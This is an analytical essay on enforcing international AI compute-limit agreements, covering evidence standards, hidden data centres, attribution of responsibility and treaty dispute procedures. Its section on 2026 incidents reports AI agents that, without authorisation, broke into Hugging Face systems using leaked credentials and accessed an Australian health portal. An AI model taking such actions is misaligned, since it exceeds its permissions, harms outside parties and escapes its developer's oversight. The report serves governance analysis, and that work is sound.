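The 0.5% chance that an alarm is real justifies a check but not a sanction, because a mistaken check does much less harm. Let W be the harm done by acting against an innocent party and M the harm done by failing to act against a guilty one. If P is the probability of guilt, acting is worthwhile when

P > W ÷ (W + M).

If punishing an innocent party is nine times as bad as letting a violator go, a sanction requires a 90% probability that a violation occurred. An unnecessary check might do only a thousandth of the harm of a missed violation. A probability of 0.1% would then be enough to justify a check, and a single alarm would meet that standard.

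Governments will disagree about both quantities. A suspected breakout raises M, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence. It may also raise W, because a false accusation against a nuclear-armed state could destroy the agreement or start a conflict.

A higher standard of proof protects the innocent, but meeting it uses up time in the response window. After setting aside two months for the response, Gan's model gave a window of 6.61 months one year into a pause and 3.74 months two years in. If the first forbidden run takes 29 days and sampling exposes it 30 days after it ends, nearly two months of the window have passed. A three-month inquiry would then fit in the longer window but not in the shorter one.

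One solution is to set a different standard of evidence for each measure. A request for records could require only an alarm, a short pause some corroboration, and a lasting penalty something close to certainty. That way, the measures that have to come early don't have to wait for certainty.

The burden of proof also matters, because the accused gains by saying nothing if inspectors must prove that an unexplained record hides a forbidden run. The case moves faster if the owner must explain every record and silence counts against them. But records also go wrong by accident. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives the example of a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, and warns that the false positives from treating every technical fault as cheating would wreck an agreement. Yet deterrence suffers if violators can pass off every discrepancy as a fault. The draft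 calls for the parties to agree beforehand on steps that end in a clear verdict of error or malice, but asks readers to suggest what those steps should be.

### Evidence that states keep secret

Two governments can reason correctly from the same alarm and reach opposite conclusions if one of them has secret intelligence. In the example above, a power alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 870 (87% divided by 0.1%). A government without other information puts the probability at 0.5% after the alarm. Another government has an informant and already thought there was a 10% chance that this cluster was breaking the rules, so after the alarm it puts the probability at 99%.

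The second government could persuade the first by revealing what it knows, but that might expose the informant and leave the government with no warning of the next violation. If it asks others to trust it without seeing the evidence, they have reason to hesitate, because intelligence assessments can be overconfident, as the assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was.

A more promising use of secret information is to decide where inspectors should look. Evidence they find on a chip or in a building can then be shown to every party without revealing what led them there. This takes time, and it can still endanger the source, because a violator will suspect a leak if inspectors go straight to the right room. Mixing these visits with random ones would make the leak less obvious.

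Whistleblowers need similar protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that companies regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors have secured. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, the employer can't tell who reported something. Rewards would encourage people to come forward but also to invent allegations, so inspectors might pay only when other evidence confirms the claim.

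### When the evidence stays ambiguous

Many cases will fall in the middle of the table, where the evidence warrants a response but can't support a sanction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists possible responses in order of increasing severity, starting with a request for clarification. Arms control agreements have used permanent commissions of experts to handle such requests. With one false alarm a day, the inspectorate could cope only if most cases ended at this stage.

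If the explanation is unsatisfactory, inspectors can open a focused investigation. They check more chips, re-run more work and interview more people at the suspect site than they could at every site. The IAEA sometimes resolves doubts by having a nuclear facility's whole inventory recounted, which is slow and costly. The prospect of such an investigation gives owners a reason to keep good records, but it also burdens compliant owners whose work looks suspicious.

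More intrusive verification gives inspectors information that the rules normally protect. A compliance test might ordinarily reveal only whether the owner passed. With the owner's cooperation, it could reveal more, and eventually inspectors might read the training code itself. Even a few kilobytes of data could reveal an algorithm. A rival government could therefore use ambiguous alarms as a pretext for spying, and owners will resist more intrusive verification unless the agreement specifies what justifies it.

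A precautionary pause means that the owner turns off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reserves this for extreme cases because of the economic cost, which depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. If every alarm in the example led to a one-day pause, the 1,000 clusters would lose 0.1% of their computing time. That is a small loss overall, but it could be serious for a company whose service goes down on a busy day. A pause also shows only that the declared clusters have stopped, and a violator could continue at a hidden site.

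The last option is to impose part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability. This is meant to stop a violator from committing a series of ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. If the standard is 90% and nothing happens below it, a violator who keeps the evidence at 30% faces no penalty.

Suppose the authority instead imposes 30% of the full penalty when the probability of guilt is 30%, as it is after a cluster fails one further test. A violator has a 78% chance of failing both tests, so it expects to lose about 23% of the full penalty. A compliant cluster rarely fails both, so it expects to lose about 0.1% of the full penalty each year. The partial penalty therefore deters cheating to some extent. But if the violator keeps what it gained, the full penalty must be more than 4.3 times the gain to make cheating unprofitable.

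The arrangement is much harder to defend as fair. Seven of every ten parties that pay are innocent, and a compliant company with unusual work may have to pay repeatedly. A lottery gives the same average result but treats identical cases differently and puts the whole penalty on a few parties. The governments would also have to agree on the probability, which they cannot do when the evidence is secret.

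Another independent test is better on both counts if there is time for it. With two further tests, a full penalty of 1.4 times the gain is enough, and almost no innocent party is penalized. Partial penalties make most sense when no more evidence is available, and even then a refundable deposit or extra inspections would be less unjust than a fine. Inspectors can also treat a series of ambiguous findings as a single case if they first rule out a shared innocent cause that would explain them all.

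### Undeclared sites

A hidden site has no trusted meter, no inspected logs and no declared work to re-run. Investigators first have to find it, and smaller sites show weaker signs. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a building with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that is unusual for its size. With 1,000 H100s, the equipment looks like a hospital's or hotel's. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container.

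The number of places to search also grows. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. At the smaller size, inspectors would also have to consider millions of ordinary commercial buildings with similar electricity use. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms, and inspectors would need permission to enter each building to check it.

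Human sources might fill part of the gap. Builders, suppliers and maintenance staff may know about a site before its first training run, which gives whistleblowers an advantage over any sensor. But smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer documents, so this evidence weakens along with the physical signs.

The 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection applies only if nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. The limit is based on a single study, in which a program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better than this public research, but nobody outside them knows by how much.

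Finding hidden chips doesn't prove that they were used for a forbidden run, and the owner may have erased the logs that would show it. But under the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors can establish a violation by counting the chips, even if they don't yet know who was using them.

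## Establishing who is responsible

When inspectors find 10,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse, the building may belong to a property company, the chips to a leasing firm, and the training program to someone abroad. Investigators therefore need to establish which chips carried out the training run, whose account ran it, which organisation wanted the model, and whether a government ordered the run, tolerated it or failed to prevent it.

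Authorities and cloud providers can act before investigators have fully established who is responsible. To stop a run, an authority only needs to know which chips are running it. To close an account, a cloud provider only needs to know which account it is, although the customer can then open another. A fine or the loss of a licence has to fall on the organisation that wanted the model, or it will punish somebody who gained little. Measures against a country, such as cutting off its supply of chips, depend on what its government did, which is usually the hardest thing to find out.

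If other states mistake a secret government programme for a company's offence, they will fine a company whose government can refund the fine. If they instead blame the government for something a company did on its own, they will punish a government that might have helped them and may give it a reason to leave the agreement.

Deterrence is also weaker if investigators can't identify the developer. In the earlier example with a 95% chance of detection and a 90% chance of response, a loss of about a sixth of the gain was enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose investigators can trace the developer in only half of cases, and an untraced developer keeps everything it gained. The loss then has to be more than 1.3 times the gain.

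### A run across three countries

Suppose a developer in country C wants to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, which would break an agreement its government has signed. The developer sets up a shell company in country B, which rents 10,000 H100s from a cloud provider in country A. The run takes 29 days and uses about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $14 million.

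| Who holds records | What the records can show | Who can demand them |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider in A | Which chips ran, for how long and on what type of work; the name and payment details on the account | Authorities in A, and perhaps in the provider's home country |
| Provider's bank in A | Which bank account the money came from | Authorities in A |
| Shell company's bank and registration agent in B | Who owns the company and who funded it | Authorities in B |
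| Developer in C | The training code, instructions to staff and the finished weights | Authorities in C |
| Government of C | Any orders, contracts or warnings | Nobody outside C, unless the agreement gives inspectors that right |

Authorities in A can probably identify the chips and the account within a day, which is enough to stop the run. To find out who owns the shell company, they have to ask B. Such requests usually go through mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities gather evidence for another's, and can take months. B may have little to hand over if its law lets people register companies without naming the real owners. Even if B cooperates, its records may name only a lawyer who signed the papers for someone else.

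Investigators may be able to get the first set of records faster through the provider's home country. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can order providers within their jurisdiction to hand over data stored abroad. That could help if A's government is slow or unwilling, but it wouldn't give investigators access to the company register in B or the developer's offices in C.

By the time B replies, the developer may have downloaded the weights and emptied the shell company's bank account, so a fine on that company would recover nothing. A's government could still penalise the cloud provider for ignoring obvious warning signs, which ought to include a newly registered company with no products and a $14 million computing bill.

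### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud providers already collect much of what the authorities in A would need. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that billing information and basic technical data would probably let a provider tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider can't tell what data the model was trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. A compute threshold depends mostly on the type of work and the amount of compute, so providers are better placed to check compute limits than most other rules about AI. However, customers may disguise their work, and the paper lists resistance to such evasion among the unsolved technical problems.

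These usage records don't show who is behind the account. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose a scheme borrowed from banking, in which providers would verify customers' identities before giving them access to a large amount of compute. Providers would also keep records, look for fraud and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government.

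In the three-country case, the main benefit is timing. If the check covers a company's real owners, the shell company has to identify them before the run, while it still needs something from the provider. If it can't or won't, the provider turns it away, and nobody has to wait months for an answer from B. A check before the run also leaves the provider with a name to give investigators if something goes wrong. Egan and Heim point out that renting has another advantage over selling, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

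A customer could avoid notice by splitting a training run across five providers and renting 2,000 chips from each. Each provider would see only 2×10²⁴ FLOP, well below a threshold of 10²⁵, although slow links between the sites would delay the training. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate against evasion, and ask the US government to explain how they can share information without breaking antitrust law.

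Large developers often own their data centres, so they have no outside provider to check them. Heim and colleagues would apply a provider's duties to companies that supply their own compute. The developer under suspicion would then keep the records, which are weak evidence unless someone independent checks them.

US rules of this kind have made little progress. In 2023, according to Egan and Heim, American cloud providers did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI compute. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed that October, told the Commerce Department to make providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. These duties did not cover domestic customers, a gap that Heim and colleagues wanted to close. The department published a draft rule in January 2024 but had not finalized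 it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The duty to report training runs came from the revoked order, but the draft identity checks also rested on a 2021 order about foreign hackers that the revocation left in place, so the department could still introduce them.

National rules would still leave a gap, because a developer can rent chips in a country that doesn't require checks. Heim and colleagues think their scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it.

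### Making silence count

A provider has a commercial reason to keep quiet about a customer who pays $14 million a month, and its government may not want to lose the business either. An agreement can penalize that silence by requiring both to report suspected violations. This duty could rest on the presumption of guilt against a party that refuses to cooperate, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also finds in nuclear non-proliferation. If inspectors later found invoices for 7 million chip-hours and no report, that would be enough to hold the provider responsible, without proof that it had helped the developer.

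Providers' duty to report should cover what their ordinary billing records would have shown them, as well as what they actually knew. Otherwise, their safest course would be not to look. If a late report brought the same penalty as silence, a provider that discovered an old violation would have an incentive to hide it. A compute agreement could offer leniency to providers and developers that report themselves, as competition authorities do for companies that confess to price-fixing.

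### Two slow cases from 2026

Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long attribution can take even when the responsible organisation cooperates. In both, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) did things that their developer, OpenAI, had not authorised. Neither incident involved a compute limit.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity itself, and announced the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

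On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in one of its tests, but staff did not connect it with the attack. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably involved, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly confirmed that its models were responsible.

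Attribution took a week from the end of the attack and depended on two companies comparing records that neither could fully interpret alone. It could have come sooner, because a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by agents in the same type of test on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Shutting everything down took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of models was shut down, but OpenAI later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

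The accounts the agents used pointed to the wrong people. Some belonged to Hugging Face users whose credentials had leaked online, and the agents stored files in a stranger's account on another service. Customer-identity checks have the same weakness, because they establish who opened an account but not who is using it now. Egan and Heim suggested that providers verify that every customer is a real legal entity, partly to stop AI systems from renting compute for themselves. A system that took over a real customer's account could get past that check.

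The other incident took much longer to come to light. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the access |
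|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in UTC) | The agent gained access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | News had reached the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

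OpenAI had records of the agent's activity, but found the incident only when the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Australian government had not noticed anything, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why. OpenAI reported the access to a general email address, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

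For most of the 92 days, either no one had looked at the records or OpenAI knew about the incident and had not told Australia. Ninety-two days is long enough for three consecutive 29-day runs on 10,000 H100s. It is also most of the 3.74 months that Gan's model allows for a finding two years into a pause.

A large training run should be easier to trace than an agent's brief visit to a website, since it occupies the same chips for weeks and produces an enormous bill. But a developer that deliberately breaks a compute limit won't search its own records and report what it finds. An agreement could at least get reports from cooperative parties sooner by setting a deadline of a few days and naming an office that reads incoming messages at all hours.

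### When a state answers for a private developer

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, published a series of articles setting out general rules for when a state is responsible for conduct that breaks international law. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. A state is responsible for what its own officials and agencies do, but not normally for what private people do merely because it happens on its territory. It becomes responsible for private conduct if the people involved act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later acknowledges and adopts their conduct as its own.

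Control is difficult to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but not for abuses the rebels committed, although the United States had financed, trained and equipped them. The court required proof that the United States had effective control over the operations in which the abuses took place. By analogy, a government would not be responsible for a laboratory's forbidden training run just because it gave the laboratory money, cheap electricity and military contracts. Investigators would need evidence that the government directed the run itself.

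Adoption may be easier to show, because it can happen in public. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as an act of the Iranian state, but it held that the continued occupation became an act of the state when Iran's leaders approved it and decided to maintain it. A government that discovers a forbidden model and gives it to its army might become responsible in much the same way.

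A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act, whoever committed the original offence. The duty to act is known as due diligence. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The court would not presume that Albania knew merely because the mines were in its waters, but it accepted indirect evidence, since a foreign victim can seldom investigate on another state's territory. Foreign investigators of a hidden data centre would face the same difficulty.

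Due diligence protects only rights that other states already have, and no general rule of international law limits training compute. A duty to stop a large run would therefore have to come from an agreement, and it would bind only the states that joined. Due diligence also requires only reasonable effort, so a government that searched properly for a hidden cluster and missed it would not have broken the duty.

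The Commission's articles also limit how an injured state may respond. It may suspend some of its own obligations towards the responsible state, but only proportionately, without force, and with the aim of bringing that state back into compliance. This rules out the punitive countermeasures that Iklé thought necessary. Governments that want punitive sanctions would have to write them into the agreement or use measures that are already lawful, such as refusing to sell chips where no treaty requires the sale.

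### The private laboratory defence

If accused, the government of C can reply that the laboratory is a private company, that officials knew nothing about the run, and that they do not direct its research. Under the test in the Nicaragua case, this reply may be enough to defeat a charge that the government ordered the run, even if it did. Governments might therefore put their secret projects in private laboratories.

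An agreement can oblige each government to stop a forbidden run within its jurisdiction, whoever started it. The government would then be responsible for stopping the run even if it denied starting it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 set a precedent by making states responsible for their national activities in space, even when private companies carry them out, and requiring states to authorise and supervise those companies.

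Suppose other governments are 95% sure that a laboratory in country C is doing a forbidden run on its own chips, but only 50% sure that C's government ordered it. If a sanction requires 90% certainty, they can't punish the government for giving the order, but they can send it their evidence and give it 48 hours to stop the run. If the chips are still running after that, the government can no longer say it didn't know. It must have failed to stop the run or chosen not to, and either would violate the agreement.

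When the chips are in a different country from the developer, each government's duty can match what it controls. Country A, where the chips are, has to stop them. Country B, where the shell company is registered, has to disclose who owns it. Country C, where the developer has its offices, has to open them to inspectors. A can act without waiting for proof about B or C.

A duty to stop the run can still come too late. If the notice arrives on day 28 of a 29-day run, a 48-hour deadline lets the developer finish. Developers also save copies of a partly trained model during training, so one that has to stop on day 20 may be able to resume at another site. The duty therefore needs a short deadline and has to cover the saved copies.

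Some governments may be unable to comply because they lack the legal power to shut down a private data centre or the expertise to find one. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the legal problem by requiring members to forbid private people from doing what the treaty forbids to states, and a compute agreement could ask states to pass similar laws before they join. Rivals might also abuse the notices to interrupt lawful work, which is a reason to require more than one alarm before sending a notice.

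Setting the size of the penalty is harder. If the penalty for failing to stop a run is much smaller than the penalty for ordering one, a government that wants the model can use a private laboratory and accept the smaller penalty. If the two penalties are equal, a weak government may be punished as heavily for incompetence as another would be for cheating. One way to tell these governments apart is to waive the penalty for a government that lets foreign inspectors into the site and helps them shut it down. A government with no control over the laboratory has little to lose by accepting, while one that ordered the run must either give it up or refuse publicly.

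## How proposed agreements move from suspicion to sanction

A deadline for stopping a run is only useful if somebody has the authority to trigger it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty that specifies in unusual detail who would have that authority. The treaty gives an accused government hours or days to respond, but it sets no deadline for the body that judges the case. Many of its numbers are best guesses that negotiators would revise.

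Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would make the political decisions. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints, would keep the chip registers and coordinate monitoring.

### From a complaint to force

Under Article XI, a government that suspects another of a violation notifies that government, the Director-General and the Council. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar explanation, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long.

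If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to step in. The Council may ask the Technical Body for documents, hold closed technical sessions or call for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The host then has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would make it harder to remove a drive containing the weights from the site, but not to send a copy over a network.

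The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors. To speed this up, the Technical Body works with governments to keep lists of approved inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks on a project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on a data centre. They are a last resort, so unless time is short, governments should first try measures such as trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council.

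The accuser doesn't have to prove the violator's intent. Under Article II, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This avoids a long argument over intent, but it also puts a careless developer who overshoots by 5% in the same category as a secret military project. The careless developer's main protection is the requirement that Protective Actions be necessary and proportionate.

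### The deadlines beside a three-day run

Suppose a government secretly installs 10,000 H100s and starts a training run. At the speed assumed earlier, the run passes the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after 2.9 days. Suppose also that another government has good evidence after one day, which is optimistic for a hidden site. The accuser can go through the full dispute procedure or, as Article X appears to allow, request an inspection without waiting for an explanation.

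| Days since the run began | Full dispute procedure | Direct request for an inspection | Compute used so far (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuser sends its notice | Accuser makes its request, and the Council agrees at once | 3.5×10²³ |
| 2 | | Host must admit inspectors | 6.9×10²³ |
| 2.5 | Acknowledgement due | | 8.6×10²³ |
| 2.9 | Run passes the limit | Run passes the limit | 10²⁴ |
| 6 | Explanation due, and the Council agrees to an inspection at once | | 2.1×10²⁴ |
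| 7 | Host must admit inspectors | | 2.4×10²⁴ |

Under the direct route, inspectors enter the site about 21 hours before the run passes the limit. In that time, they have to find the run and somebody has to stop it. Under the full procedure, they arrive four days after the run passes the limit.

Both columns assume that the Council decides on the day it receives the request. Articles X to XII set no deadline for that decision or for the Council's ruling on whether a violation took place. If the Council took two weeks to approve an inspection after receiving the explanation, inspectors would get in on day 21, when the run would have used 7.3×10²⁴ FLOP.

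Scher and colleagues hope their timetable is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. A government can plan to wait if it expects a decision within 12 hours, but may decide that waiting is too dangerous if it has no idea when the decision will come. A deadline for the Council would therefore reduce the risk of a hasty attack as well as speed up inspections.

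An accuser may have more time than the timetable allows on paper. Keeping more than 16 H100s outside a declared facility is a violation, so a government that notices the chips arriving can act before a training run starts. Owners must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips and update their register at least every 90 days. Delivering and connecting 10,000 chips probably takes weeks, which is long enough for the full procedure if the Council is quick.

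Late access can also be worthwhile. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, partly to allow for better algorithms. If the violator is aiming for 10²⁵ FLOP, access on day 7 still leaves 22 days to stop the run.

### A vote the accused can block

The draft requires consensus on the Council for a challenge inspection. If the United States suspects a hidden site in China, China can block the inspection, and the United States can likewise block inspections on its own territory. The draft also requires consensus for every "proactive" Council decision, a term it doesn't define but which presumably covers finding a violation.

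This is worse for enforcement than a right to turn inspectors away. An agreement can penalise a refusal, but under the MIRI draft an accused Council member can block the inspection with a vote that the treaty allows. The duty to open the site within 24 hours then never arises, so there is no refusal to penalise.

At declared sites, a run above 10²² FLOP can't begin until American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing. Either country can therefore keep the chips idle by vetoing the run, whereas disagreement about a suspected hidden site lets any chips there keep running.

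One argument for the veto is that neither country is likely to sign an agreement that lets its main rival send inspectors into its military bases at will. Scher and colleagues say they gave the two countries this power to reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", and they kept the Council small so that it could change the rules quickly.

The procedure works better when the suspected laboratory is in a third country, because that country has no vote and the United States and China need only agree with each other. The draft allows the Council to add members, but each new member would receive a veto. If five members each had an independent 90% chance of supporting an inspection, all five would support it only 59% of the time.

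Accusers also have reason to withhold evidence from the Technical Body, because it must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. Taken literally, this rule covers a Chinese engineer's report about a hidden Chinese site. Other provisions protect whistleblowers' names, but a report describing a room that only six people have entered could still reveal who wrote it. A government with a good source would probably keep the report to itself, so the Council would have less evidence to judge.

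### Acting without the Council

The draft provides a drastic remedy for a blocked vote. The United States and China each keep an independent verification programme based on their own intelligence services. If either of them, or any other party, has "credible evidence" of a serious violation, Article XII allows it to take Protective Actions before the Council has reviewed them.

The government that acts decides for itself whether its evidence is credible. It must publish a statement naming the activities and equipment it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation. The action must end if the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, the violator verifiably gives up or destroys the equipment, or the acting government concludes that the threat is over.

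The Council reviews each action afterwards and may penalise a government that acted without good reason. But the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, so the penalty would apply only to weaker states, which are less able to attack a foreign data centre.

An appeal to the Security Council has the same problem, since both countries have a veto there too. In a dispute between them, each would be left with measures it can take alone, from trade restrictions and visa bans to sabotage and bombing. No independent body would have confirmed the violation before they used these measures. The disputes in which the draft relies most heavily on the threat to attack data centres are also those in which an attack would be most dangerous.

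The legal basis is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about how far the article permits force before an attack begins, and a training run is not an attack in the ordinary sense. Parties to the treaty would at least have accepted Protective Actions in advance, but the draft also covers countries outside the treaty, which would not have accepted them.

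### The Chemical Weapons Convention's reversed vote

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997, but they don't adopt its voting rule. Under the convention, any member can request an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

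Stopping an inspection therefore takes 31 votes. If both governments in the dispute sit on the council, 39 other members can vote, and the accuser needs only nine who won't vote to stop the inspection. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, a single opponent can prevent an inspection.

If a Council consisting only of the United States and China adopted the convention's rule, nobody could object when one asked to inspect the other, so each could send inspectors up to the yearly limit. That limit already prevents endless nuisance requests, so the veto mainly protects secrets. The convention protects secrets through managed access, which allows the host to cover equipment, switch off screens and restrict inspectors to some rooms they pick at random. This suits a rule about chips fairly well, because inspectors can count racks of processors without seeing what is on them.

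The convention is slower once inspectors reach the country. The host may take up to 108 hours after their arrival to let them inside the requested perimeter, which is longer than the three-day run. Combining the convention's 12-hour vote with the MIRI draft's 24 hours for access would cap the total at 36 hours. In the calendar above, inspectors would then be inside by day 2.5, about nine hours before the run passed the limit.

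This combination looks sound in theory, but the convention's rule is untested. No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, even though not every member had complied. After Syria joined in 2013, investigators from the organisation that administers the convention repeatedly confirmed the use of chemical weapons there, but through fact-finding missions rather than challenge inspections.

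Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. A request is a public accusation, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim that they cleared it. A request may also expose an intelligence source or provoke one in return. The same reasons would apply to compute, although a data centre full of chips is harder to clean up in a few days than a small chemical laboratory.

A powerful country may also keep a veto in its own law. The 1998 American law that implements the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If a president did so, every member would see the refusal and could treat it as evidence. A blocked vote in the MIRI draft's Council would be easier to explain as an honest disagreement about the case.

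### How other plans connect a finding to a consequence

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) divides enforcement into measures that block a violation and measures that punish it. It compares this with income tax, where employers withhold tax before paying workers and the tax office later collects whatever is still owed. Chips that have a built-in cap on operations, or that need a licence to work, would block a forbidden run. If an audit found a violation anyway, regulators could fine the data centre or seize the chips.

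A working cap on compute would need no complaint, Council or vote, because the run would stop at the limit. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that this is possible for compute because people can copy data and algorithms easily but need physical chips to use them. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of the hardware isn't ready. Fines and seizures depend on a regulator willing to act against the data centre's owner, which is doubtful when the owner is the regulator's own government.

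Two other proposals change who makes the decision. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025, would require audits of the largest models and of their developers' security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could then pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The institutes wouldn't need to prove cheating, but they would have to agree on how dangerous a model was, which is harder than agreeing on a number of operations. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, includes an international tribunal. An accused government would find a tribunal's ruling harder to block than a council vote, but tribunals rarely rule within three days.

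Under Plan A, the agreement that the AI Futures Project recommends, a country that broke the deal would face a much blunter consequence, the risk of losing its newest chips. Each side's newest chips would be in places the other could reach. The blogger TheZvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that this threat, "mutually assured compute destruction", is one of the few parts of the plan that most people discuss.

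For anything less serious, Plan A leaves the response to governments. In the discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a respondent from the plan's side says countries would have to "muddle through and handle things on a case by case basis". The respondent calls this "relatively structureless" but says it would still be much better than what exists now, and invites better suggestions.

This leaves a large gap between doing nothing and destroying a rival's chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would require data centres that train AI to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and to be able to prove what code they are running. Suppose a data centre understates the size of a run by 20%. Its records might reveal this, but nobody would destroy a country's chips over it, and the plan's structure doesn't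 specify what would happen instead. A violator could exploit this gap by committing a series of small violations.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that the plan's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He objects that a plan can't test a policy by assuming the political change the policy requires. A procedure for ordinary disputes wouldn't answer that objection, but it might keep some disagreements from leading to collapse.

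*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on how well states can check one another's compliance. The evidence they need depends partly on the planned response to a violation. A cap built into a chip needs only a tamper-proof counter. A council that includes the accused state needs evidence that the accuser is willing to show that state. A government acting alone has to convince only itself at first, but it will need evidence it can show its allies when it asks them to join in sanctions.

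| Plan or treaty | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Response | Safeguard against error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: inspection | Credible information about dangerous AI activity | Council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours; Council's decision unspecified | Challenge inspection | Both sides approve the inspectors; 20 a year |
| Scher and colleagues: sanction | Council finds a violation | Council, apparently by consensus | Unspecified | Monitoring, surrender of hardware, call for sanctions or Protective Actions | Time to explain beforehand; consensus |
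| Scher and colleagues: Protective Actions | Credible evidence of a serious violation | Any party | Unspecified | Sabotage, seizure or force | Last resort; public statement; later review |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues: before a violation | A run reaches a cap or lacks a licence | Limits built into the hardware | At once | The run can't continue | Unspecified in the general framework |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues: after a violation | An audit finds a violation | Regulators | Unspecified in the general framework | Fines, seizure of chips | Unspecified in the general framework |
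| Plan A | Collapse of the deal, or a lesser dispute | Each government | Left to governments | Destruction of chips, or case by case | Left to governments |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member's request | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object | 12 hours to object; access up to 108 hours after arrival | Challenge inspection | Council can stop abusive requests; managed access |

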